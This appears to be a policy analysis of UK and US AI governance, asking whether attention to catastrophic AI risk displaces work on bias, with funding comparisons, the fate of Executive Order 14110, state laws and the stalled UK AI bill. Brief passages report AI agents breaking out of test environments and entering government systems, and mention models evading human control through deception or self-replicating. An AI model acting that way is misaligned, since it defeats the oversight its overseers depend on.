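Later evidence suggests that economic growth has taken up at least as much of ministers' attention as catastrophe. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that the government had concentrated on the growth benefits of AI and had taken important steps against some risks, "especially around national security", but that the laws protecting people's rights remained patchy. A witness to the same inquiry, in evidence published by the UK Parliament, complained that the government's AI opportunities plan did not mention human rights, and expected a promised AI bill to cover "tomorrow's models, not today's". A bill limited in that way would be the clearest way for concern about catastrophe to push bias off the agenda, because officials drafting a law for frontier models have little reason to think about hiring tools.

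### The Lords' forecast after 2026

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's request for a rebalance depended on its view that a catastrophe was some way off. It used a threshold of roughly 1,000 deaths in the UK or £10 billion in damage, and judged that AI was unlikely to cause that much harm within three years, though it did not rule it out. That period ends in February 2027, and by early December 2026 no known AI incident had caused harm on that scale in the UK.

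The peers' reasons for confidence have held up less well. They thought it "highly likely" that no existential catastrophe would happen within a decade, and they called wider concern about one exaggerated. One of their witnesses, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had said that language models could not make and carry out long plans, but he warned that researchers might solve this in less than 20 years. Agents have since broken out of test environments and entered government systems. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October 2026 that incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had increased pressure on governments to regulate. The peers had hoped that concern about existential risk would decline as people came to understand AI better, but it has grown.

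The committee's practical advice on catastrophe has held up better than its forecast. The committee pointed out that there were no agreed warning signs for a rapid, uncontrollable increase in AI's abilities. It also wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models, because relying on promises from a few companies would be "naïve". So although it wanted less emphasis on catastrophe, it still asked for stronger powers to prevent one. The government could have granted the committee's requests on both bias and frontier models, since they did not compete.

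### Money and staff

The UK publishes enough figures to compare AISI roughly with the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces equality law in Great Britain. Spending plans from DSIT, the science department at the time, gave AISI £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million. If the government spreads this evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, AISI will have £100 million in each of those years.

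Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that the EHRC's budget had been frozen at £17.1 million since 2012, apart from a small increase expected in the coming year. She described this as a 35 percent cut over ten years, during which the EHRC had also taken on new work such as gender pay gap reporting.

| | AISI | EHRC |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Testing frontier models | Enforcing equality and human rights law |
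| Annual budget | £60 million planned, before the extra £120 million | £17.1 million |
| AI specialists | More than 100 technical staff | No AI governance specialists or data scientists in the Lords' survey of 2024 |

The staff figure for the AI Security Institute (AISI) comes from the institute. By these numbers, AISI's planned budget was about three and a half times the EHRC's even before the new money.

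That ratio is a poor measure of how much weight the UK gives each risk. AISI works only on AI, while the EHRC deals with every kind of discrimination, so its spending on AI bias must be a small part of £17.1 million. But the EHRC is not the only body that deals with bias. The Information Commissioner's Office had nine people working on AI governance in the Lords' survey and many more on related issues. AISI also needs expensive equipment. About 87 percent of its £35.5 million budget for 2023–24 was for capital spending, which the EHRC's legal work hardly requires. Nobody has added up the relevant part of each regulator's budget, so there is no good comparison of what the UK spends on AI bias and on catastrophic risk.

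The dates also count against the idea that AISI took the EHRC's money. According to Parallel Parliament's *Equality and Human Rights Commission* (2017), a government review in 2012, eleven years before AISI existed, settled on £17.1 million as adequate for the EHRC's legal duties. Future Governance Forum's *Vital institutions 01* (2026) attributes the EHRC's difficulties to austerity, conflicts over identity and a perception of political bias. Concern about AI catastrophe can't explain the original freeze, though it could help explain why ministers did not end it.

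Decisions about new money are more revealing. Local Government Lawyer reported that the EHRC had warned it would need more funding to apply the government's AI principles and had received none. The government later promised to discuss regulators' AI needs with them before its 2025 spending review, but Stephenson said that no such discussion took place with the EHRC. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) counted £621 million in listed spending in the October 2026 package. Two-thirds of that was for AISI, biosecurity and two cyber defence programmes, none of which is for reducing discrimination. The Treasury did include £10 million a year to study AI's effects on jobs, so it was willing to pay for work on a more immediate concern.

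The record of one government department comes closest to showing that work on catastrophic risk displaced work on bias. In March 2023, the government promised a central team to help existing regulators deal with AI, including its risks to fairness. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee found that at the end of November, regulators still did not know how the team, which had 23 staff, would work. By then, the department responsible for the team had set up AISI and held a world summit. The committee wrote that the delay "reflects prioritisation choices". This is an outside judgment, and it doesn't show that officials weighed one project against the other. It still fits the distraction claim better than the gap between AISI's budget and the EHRC's does.

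A shortage of experts does not seem to be the main obstacle. Ofcom, the communications regulator, told the human rights committee that it had about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, so a regulator with enough money can hire them. The government could also have given the EHRC modest help without threatening AISI. If a data scientist costs £100,000 a year, an invented but plausible figure, ten of them for three years would cost £3 million, or 2.5 percent of AISI's extra £120 million. Neglect is therefore a more likely explanation than competition for scarce funds.

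American figures show that simply comparing budgets can be misleading. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has $435 million this year, several times AISI's budget, but its staffing is at a historic low, according to Bloomberg Law's *House Republicans Propose $55 Million Funding Cut for EEOC* (2026). House Republicans wanted to cut its budget to $379.5 million, while the White House proposed raising it to $455 million. The dispute over its hiring guidelines is about discrimination law and would exist even if nobody worried about AI catastrophe.

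### When bias is the reason to dismiss catastrophe

Concern about present harms can also draw attention away from catastrophic risk. In 2023, the journal Nature published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to this and similar articles, argues that the greater the possible disaster, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. The editorial's evidence of present harm is sound, but it has no bearing on how likely a future disaster is.

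It is a mistake to treat the reality of one harm as evidence against the other. The Lords committee came close to this mistake when it warned that concern about existential risk "must not distract" from immediate priorities, although it also examined the evidence on catastrophe separately and asked for safety tests. Critics of catastrophic risk have better arguments, such as the weakness of probability estimates, and people who work on bias are entitled to ask for a larger share of public money.

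It is unclear whether such dismissals have done any damage. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read only headlines about immediate harms, which could show whether those headlines reduce concern about extinction, but their article concentrates on the effect of the existential headlines. In British politics, there is little sign that concern about bias has held back work on catastrophe, since AISI's budget has grown while the EHRC's has barely changed. Researchers in the two fields mostly ignore each other, and attacks are rare.

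### Where the claim holds

The evidence most supports the claim about politicians, but only in a limited form. In 2023, British ministers set up a well-funded body for frontier risks within months but were slow to help the regulators that deal with bias. Concern about catastrophe may have drawn some attention away from bias, but economic growth also took a great deal of attention, and nobody knows what ministers would have done about bias if they had never heard of extinction risk from AI. The best evidence is on the claim about the public, and most of it goes against the claim. The claim about budgets is unproven because the main causes of the funding gap are older than the concern about AI catastrophe.

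Persuading people to talk less about catastrophe would therefore be an unreliable way to help victims of bias, since ministers could devote the freed time and money to economic growth. A joint strategy would protect victims better if it named an official responsible for bias and gave the equality regulator its own funding for AI work, because a new alarm about frontier models could not easily displace these commitments.

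## The combined US policy and its reversal

The United States is the best test so far of whether a joint policy lasts. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which covered both bias and catastrophic risk. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Since then, federal officials and state legislatures have mostly handled the two risks separately.

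An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can use powers that Congress has already granted in new ways, but it can't create new powers, and any later president can cancel it with a signature.

### Executive Order 14110

*Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, lists eight principles. The first is that AI must be safe and secure, and the fourth is that AI policy must advance equity and civil rights.

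The rules on catastrophic risk applied to "dual-use foundation models". These were general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts) that performed well at dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The last example meant that the order covered loss of control as well as misuse.

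The order gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to make developers of such models report to the government. Developers had to describe any current or planned training, who held the finished parameters, how they protected those parameters from theft, and how the models performed in red-team tests. Until the government published guidance on testing, the reports had to include any tests a developer had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities or self-replication. The legal authority was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence.

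The Commerce Department could define the technical conditions for reporting. Until it did, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report it. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days, so officials would know who could train a very large model. But the order gave them no power to stop the model's release.

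The order divided the work on bias among several departments. The attorney general had to coordinate civil rights enforcement and convene the heads of federal civil rights offices. The Labor Department had to publish guidance for federal contractors that used AI in hiring, and the housing department had to explain how using tenant-screening tools could break the law. The health department had to plan for the use of algorithms in public benefits, including checks for unjust denials and appeals to a human. The order only "encouraged" two financial regulators to consider requiring lenders to check their models for bias.

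On catastrophic risk, the order required frontier developers to hand over information. On bias, it mostly told agencies to explain and enforce existing law, and it gave ordinary employers no new duties. The White House monitored progress on both, but no single regulator oversaw them. The order's definition of red-teaming did cover both, since it included "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as well as misuse.

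### What agencies did under the order

By January 2024, the government was compelling developers to report their safety tests, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024). The Commerce Department later confirmed that companies had told it about their test results and plans to train powerful models. For the order's first anniversary, a second White House *Fact Sheet* (2024) reported that agencies had finished all of the more than 100 actions due in the first year. On bias, the Labor Department published its guidance for contractors in April 2024, and the housing department published its guidance on tenant screening in May.

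That is a good record for a government, but many of the tasks were to publish a document. The count doesn't show whether any contractor's hiring tool became fairer or any frontier model became safer.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent regulation that would have required developers to report every quarter, but it hadn't finished the regulation when Biden left office. A finished regulation might have slowed the reversal, because an agency normally has to consult the public and give reasons that a court can review before it repeals one. The danger of a reversal was already obvious after the November election, when *Federal Agencies Take Action on AI One Year After AI Executive Order* (2024), by lawyers at the firm Mintz, said that Trump "may well withdraw" the executive order.

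### What became of each half

The revocation ended Biden's instructions but did not automatically undo everything agencies had done to carry them out. Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), which told his advisers to review all policies and regulations made under Biden's order and to write an action plan. It also called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

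Frontier developers no longer had to report, but the government kept the office that tested their models. Biden's administration had set it up as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Trump's Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) calls it "our main AI testing office".

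The work on bias suffered more. On his second day, Trump revoked a 1965 executive order that banned federal contractors from discriminating and required them to take affirmative action. The Labor Department's guidance on AI in hiring had relied heavily on that order. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission also removed its own AI guidance from its website. Biased hiring remained illegal under laws passed by Congress, but employers had less official guidance on how those laws applied to AI. The Justice Department has since taken a narrower view of what those laws forbid.

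Some protection survived in the government's own use of AI. In April 2025, the White House budget office replaced Biden's rules for agencies but kept requirements for testing, impact assessments and human oversight in high-impact uses, including decisions that affect people's civil rights. It dropped the instruction to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination. An agency must still check a benefits algorithm before using it, but the White House no longer specifically tells the agency to compare error rates between groups.

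### The AI Action Plan and the order on "woke AI"

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. On catastrophic risk, the plan continued much of Biden's policy. It called for the renamed testing office to evaluate frontier models for cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear dangers, in partnership with developers. It also called for laboratories with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders, an idea also in Biden's order. The main change was that testing was voluntary for developers.

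The plan reversed federal policy on bias by calling for the government's standards institute to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its guide to managing AI risks. On the same day, Trump signed an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order treats DEI as a threat to both qualities, citing as one example an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the American founders.

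That was a real fault, and developers can cause it by correcting clumsily for bias. But the order on "woke AI" uses "bias" to mean a political slant in a model's answers, while Biden's order meant unequal treatment of people. The hiring tool from the earlier example could answer political questions neutrally and still select half of the men and 30 percent of the women. The "woke AI" order does not require anyone to look for such a gap, and it applies only to what the government buys.

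In June 2026, Trump signed the order that set up voluntary federal reviews of frontier models. By then he had restored part of the policy on catastrophic risk, without making it mandatory, but had not restored the policy on bias.

### The split among the states

States have generally legislated on one risk at a time. Colorado's law of May 2024 addressed bias, requiring developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions such as hiring and lending. According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026), employers would have needed risk management programmes, impact assessments and annual reviews. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but the legislature postponed it to the end of June.

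Colorado's AI law never took effect. On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. Two weeks later, the Justice Department joined the case, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintended differences between groups and by exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past wrongs. In the department's announcement (Justice Department, 2026), an official said that such laws require companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

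A federal court temporarily blocked the law on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May, and the governor signed it on 14 May, 35 days after xAI sued. The lawsuit was not the only cause, as legislators had been trying to revise the law since 2024. The new version passed the state senate by 34 votes to 1 and the house by 57 to 6. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both versions, told CBS News that the first was "pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead of my time" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

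The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) lists the law's main duties. A deployer must tell people when it uses AI in an important decision. If the result is bad for someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the AI's role, and the person can correct false data and ask a human to reconsider. Developers must give deployers documents on the system's limits and training data. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually allow a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking it to court.

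These rights are more useful against a mistake in one person's file than against bias, which shows only across many applicants. The impact assessments in the old law might have revealed such bias. Enforcement may also be light at first, because the attorney general plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). The US Chamber of Commerce, which submitted the comments, wants businesses to have at least another year to prepare.

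California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The governor signed it in September 2025, and it took effect three months later. New York's RAISE Act requires frontier developers to report incidents within 72 hours and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Tracker, a compliance website. Illinois went further and passed the first US law to require yearly independent safety audits of frontier developers, as Trahan notes.

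| State law | Risk | From signature to start | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | Bias | Never started | Prevent algorithmic discrimination |
| Colorado, 2026 | Bias, mostly through notice and appeal | About 7 months | Tell people about AI decisions and offer human review |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Catastrophic risk | About 3 months | Publish safety plans and report incidents |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Catastrophic risk | About 12 months | Publish safety plans and report incidents |

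There are exceptions to the pattern of frontier laws succeeding and bias laws failing. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter frontier bill that had nothing to do with bias. California also has privacy rules on automated decisions, starting on the same day as Colorado's new law, that generally require a business either to let people opt out of such decisions or to offer an appeal to a human. These rules give employers a reason to test for bias, because a company can avoid the opt-out for a tool that only assesses applicants' ability to do a job, provided that the tool works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

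The number of companies a law affects may matter more than its subject. SB 53 applies to a few very large developers, most of which had already published safety plans of some kind. Colorado's first law would have applied to employers, lenders, landlords and many others, some of whom had good reason to complain about the cost.

### Federal action against state laws

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI at all, which would affect both bias and catastrophic risk. According to Trahan, after the Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws in 2025, the White House tried to put the ban into a defence bill and, when that failed too, ordered the Justice Department to challenge the states.

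Trump signed that order in December 2025. It created a task force to sue states over their AI laws, directed the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones, and put some broadband money at risk for states that had them. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the administration needs a court or Congress to do it. In *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg connects the Colorado case to this order and to the White House's March 2026 framework for federal legislation.

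The order targeted state AI laws in general but criticised only Colorado's by name. It said that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results, an argument the Justice Department repeated in April. If officials had objected only to the burden on companies, California's frontier law would have been an obvious first target, since it was already in force and applied to the country's leading developers. They instead chose a bias law that had not yet taken effect, which suggests that they objected to its aims as well as the burden it would impose.

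### The federal bills of 2026

The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, concentrated on catastrophic risk and the effects of AI on workers. According to Roll Call, it defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. Those figures match California's. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish safety plans, including for models they used only internally, and could pay up to $1 million a day for violations. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that they would also face audits twice a year.

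The draft's three-year preemption covered state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but not laws on their use. On paper, states could keep most of their protections against bias, because those usually apply to employers and other deployers. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would become federal standards that state attorneys general could still enforce. In effect, the federal government would take responsibility for catastrophic risk and leave bias to the states.

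The division is not always clear. Colorado's new law makes developers document their training data and known limitations, and a company could argue that this regulates development. If a court agreed, employers would lose information they need to check for bias. Safety groups also disliked the preemption. Roll Call quoted Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praising the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but objecting that it did not justify taking powers from the states.

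On 23 July the sponsors introduced a narrower, separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, drawn from the larger one, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes rules that are stricter for larger developers and include independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. The narrower bill did not pass Congress quickly. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed through committee, but none had reached the House floor, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

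The Senate draft reported that month was also about catastrophic risk. According to Stan, it would require frontier developers to design their products to prevent such risks. If the government blocked a model, the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators were the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had published no text, and they still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

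In November, the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Trahan now proposes a stronger FRONTIER Act. It would place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies, require developers to report near misses as well as incidents, and let the government order a company to correct a problem or pause a model. She describes an "emerging bipartisan consensus on catastrophic risk" and wants Congress to turn it into law first.

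| Proposal | Risk covered | Treatment of state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June | Catastrophic risk, with provisions on jobs | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Catastrophic risk | Sets uniform national standards for frontier developers |
| Senate draft, September | Catastrophic risk | Overrides state AI laws |
| Trahan's revision, December | Catastrophic risk | A subject for negotiation |

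None of these proposals makes bias a main concern. Standalone bills about bias have fared no better in Congress. For example, the AI Civil Rights Act that Senator Ed Markey introduced in 2024 did not become law.

A stronger frontier law still needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expected the Democrats to hold perhaps 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto. Hashim thinks Congress will probably pass a tough frontier bill in early 2027 and that Trump might sign it. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, expects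 the threat of a veto to favour lighter rules. Adding strong rules on bias would make both a signature and an override harder to get, given how the administration treated Colorado.

### Why the order did not last

The civil rights provisions in Biden's order may have led to its revocation, and so to the loss of its rules on frontier AI. The Republican platform of July 2024 lends this explanation some support. It promised to repeal the order, saying that it hindered innovation and "imposes Radical Leftwing Ideas on the development of this technology". The second complaint hardly applies to a duty to report tests for biological weapons. Trump's administration later kept the testing office and the screening of synthetic DNA, but dropped most of the work on bias. Since Trump accepted some of the safety policy, he might have left the order in place if it had covered only frontier AI.

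The other explanation is that a president can revoke any predecessor's executive order. Trump revoked Biden's AI order as part of a list, where CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* places it at subsection (ggg), the 59th entry. The list had 78 entries and included orders on climate change, immigration and Covid-19, so officials may not have considered the AI order's two halves separately.

In May 2025, Trump's administration announced that it would also rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, which had no civil rights provisions. The rule, issued by Biden's Commerce Department that January, would have restricted exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of the parameters of powerful models. Officials argued that it would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with other countries, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. Their objection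 to burdens on AI companies was evidently enough, on its own, for them to drop a security measure.

Presidents do not revoke every order they inherit. Biden kept Trump's 2019 order on American leadership in AI. In June 2025, Trump amended a cybersecurity order that Biden had signed in his last week in office, removing some parts and keeping others. He could have done the same with Executive Order 14110 by removing the section on civil rights and keeping the reporting duties. He could also have restored those duties later in a separate order. Instead, the administration waited until June 2026 to set up a review scheme and made it voluntary, even though the scheme did not include measures on bias.

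Compulsory reporting did not return soon after the civil rights provisions were gone, as it should have if they had been the main problem. This is the best evidence against the idea that bundling was decisive. Trump could end the policy so easily because of its legal form, and he wanted to largely because he opposed binding rules on companies. The civil rights provisions probably gave him a further reason, but he might well have ended the frontier rules even without them.

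The administration's own papers would provide better evidence. If the officials who reviewed Biden's policies wanted to keep the reporting duties but found them too closely associated with the rest of the order, bundling did damage. If they objected to compulsory reporting itself, separating the risks would not have saved it. Researchers could also compare Biden's technology and security orders and regulations that placed similar costs on companies, to see whether Trump revoked the ones with civil rights provisions more often.

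Trump has put bias and catastrophic risk into separate orders, so the next change of party in the White House will provide another test. If a Democrat takes office in January 2029 and revokes the order on "woke AI" but keeps the voluntary reviews of frontier models, that would suggest that a frontier policy lasts longer when it is separate from the dispute over bias. If the new president revokes both, the weakness lies in governing by executive order. A statute would be harder to undo, since repeal takes a vote of both houses and the president's signature, but Colorado's legislature replaced its own statute before any of its duties took effect.

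## The UK's delayed AI bill

American politicians undid existing AI rules, but the UK has had few to undo. In July 2024, Labour promised a law on the most powerful AI models, and the government still hadn't introduced one in early December 2026. Ministers widened the planned law in the meantime, so the UK is a useful case for studying whether scope and delay are linked. It is an imperfect test of a policy covering both bias and catastrophic risk, though, because the subject ministers are known to have added was copyright, not bias.

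### Plans that named both risks

The Conservative government's National AI Strategy, a ten-year plan published in September 2021, covered both bias in algorithms and the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's and aims that people did not intend. The government wrote that it took this risk seriously. It promised a white paper, a statement of proposals that often comes before a law, for early 2022, but published it about a year late, in March 2023. The white paper imposed no legal duties, so the range of subjects is unlikely to have caused the delay. A more likely cause is that the UK had three prime ministers in 2022.

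The white paper contained five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and a way to contest decisions and obtain redress. Fairness covered discrimination, and safety was broad enough to include dangerous models. Ministers wanted existing regulators to apply the principles in their own fields, at first without any new legal duty to do so, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023). In that report, the MPs on the committee listed twelve challenges for anyone who governs AI:

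1. bias that society finds unacceptable
2. loss of privacy
3. fake material that misrepresents what someone did or thinks
4. access to the very large datasets that powerful AI needs
5. access to computing power
6. "black box" systems that can't explain their results
7. whether developers should have to publish their code
8. copyright and other intellectual property
9. liability when somebody uses a developer's model to do harm
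10. disruption to jobs
11. international coordination
12. the possibility that AI threatens human life

The MPs worded the last item cautiously, saying that if such a threat was possible, governance had to protect national security. Although they had listed twelve concerns, they asked for "a tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the next King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws for the coming session of Parliament. Such a bill could address one or two of the concerns without covering the rest. The speech of November 2023 contained no AI bill, and two of the listed concerns, copyright and international coordination, later became reasons to delay one.

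### A narrow law on the most powerful models

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. After Labour won the election, the new government committed only to "seek to establish" suitable legislation in the King's Speech that July, and it left AI off the list of bills for the session. Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, had wanted to put the voluntary codes for frontier AI "on a statutory footing" and to make developers release their safety data, according to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*.

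The government first planned a short bill about large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. It would have required developers to let AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, test their models. The plan targeted catastrophic risk, not uses such as hiring.

Even this narrow bill did not appear, most likely because the UK wanted to stay close to the US. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could hold back innovation, and the UK joined the US in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025), a law firm's commentary from March, links the bill's delay to the same wish to align with the US. This is a lawyer's interpretation rather than a minister's admission, but the dates fit, and the bill had not yet been widened at that point.

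### AISI gives up bias

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks, such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crimes like fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute's 2023 plans had included research on AI's effects on society, so the announcement changed its stated focus as well as its name.

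The announcement paired bias with freedom of speech, which is odd unless "bias" means political slant, as it does in Trump's orders. It did not distinguish political slant from unequal treatment, and it did not assign work on either to another body with comparable money or access to models.

A fair case for the decision is that a young institute with a few dozen researchers may do better work on a short list of dangers, and that equality law already had its own regulator. But the only British officials who regularly see frontier models before release no longer prioritise checking them for unequal treatment of people. If one of those models were later used to rank job applicants, the equality regulator would have no earlier work to build on.

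The renaming shows that ministers were separating bias from catastrophic risk in February 2025. Widening the bill four months later did not reverse that decision.

### Copyright joins the bill

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it under copyright. In late 2024 the government consulted on a plan to let them use copyrighted work for training unless the owner opted out. Most of the creative industries rejected the plan, according to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026), and their allies in the House of Lords looked for a bill they could use to fight it.

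The Data (Use and Access) Bill was mostly about other things, but it became the subject of a dispute over AI and copyright, which Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2025) follows through May 2025. On 12 May, the Lords voted for an amendment to make AI developers more open about their use of copyright works. The Commons removed it two days later. The Lords then reinstated a rewritten version, which the Commons rejected on 22 May. By then the amendment was the last obstacle to the bill. To settle the dispute, ministers accepted a duty to report to Parliament on copyright and AI, and the bill became law on 19 June.

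During this quarrel, Kyle postponed the AI bill to the next session. He now wanted a "comprehensive" bill covering copyright as well as safety. Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*, relaying a Guardian report, put the delay at a year or more, with the next King's Speech possibly as late as May 2026.

A wider scope could hold up a law. When the government published its copyright report on 18 March 2026, two months before the King's Speech, it no longer favoured the opt-out (Communications and Digital Committee, *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report*, 2026), but it had not settled on a replacement. A bill on model testing alone could have been ready in time for the speech, since AISI had been testing models for over two years, but one that also had to resolve copyright could not, because ministers hadn't decided what they wanted it to do.

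The AI bill's delay also helped to widen its scope, which then added to the delay. When Kyle added copyright, the bill had already gone eleven months without reaching Parliament. Because it had not been introduced, it was a convenient place for the government to move an argument it was losing elsewhere. If the testing bill had been before the Commons in the autumn of 2024, ministers would have found it harder to add copyright to it.

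It is also uncertain how much the "comprehensive" bill came to cover. In evidence published by UK Parliament, the witness to the human rights inquiry who expected the bill to cover only "tomorrow's models" also mentioned rumours that its consultation had slipped "into the new year". The evidence seems to date from late 2025, months after Kyle's decision. If the witness was right, the bill grew to include copyright but not the ordinary uses of AI in which most bias occurs.

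### Why ministers gave up compulsory testing

In September 2025, Liz Kendall replaced Kyle, and Kanishka Narayan became the minister for AI. Hersey (2026) observed in *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern* that by March 2026 the government talked less about safety than about "sovereignty", meaning Britain's ability to secure and shape the AI it depends on. Narayan told Hersey's publication, MLex, that AISI needed no further legal powers and that the government could regulate quickly if something went wrong.

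The King's Speech of May 2026 included a "regulating for growth" bill, which would let companies try out new products under relaxed rules, but no AI bill. In a debate on 4 June (Hansard, 2026), the Labour peer Lord Watson asked why his own party had dropped its promise on the most powerful models. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, said the commitment had been "abandoned without explanation", and the Conservative Lord Harper asked the minister, Baroness Lloyd, to explain why.

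Lloyd replied that AI has many uses and that existing regulators understand the risks in their own sectors, so the government preferred to regulate AI where people use it. In January it had written to 19 regulators to ask how they would enable safe innovation with AI. Lloyd's argument is reasonable for hiring tools and medical software, but it does not explain why ministers no longer wanted to require a few frontier developers to submit to tests, because no sector regulator supervises those companies. Lord Holmes, who had called the debate, pointed out that it also does not help in a field without a competent regulator. He had opened the debate with the example of young people whom software rejects for jobs without their knowledge.

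Narayan gave a fuller answer on 8 July, in the evidence session published as the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). As far as he knew, no country outside the United States had a legal right to see models before release. He said Britain was nevertheless the only other country that saw them, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. It had this access "as a result of capability, not statute", because the companies cooperated with AISI on the strength of its work. Narayan didn't rule out a law but wanted proof that it would improve on an arrangement that was working.

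Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, doubted how well voluntary testing was working. He noted that AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had only interim results for two Anthropic models because it had so little time to test them. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail, but he accepted that the government could not stop a release. His argument is strongest as a description of the past, because voluntary testing gives no protection against a developer that stops cooperating. A legal duty to allow tests would not make AISI's staff less capable.

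On the same day, Kendall was answering questions as technology secretary in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). Two weeks later, Andy Burnham had become prime minister and broken up her department, and peers were demanding to know what would happen to AI funding and strategy, Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*. Narayan kept the AI brief and was promoted to attend Cabinet, in a post split between the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

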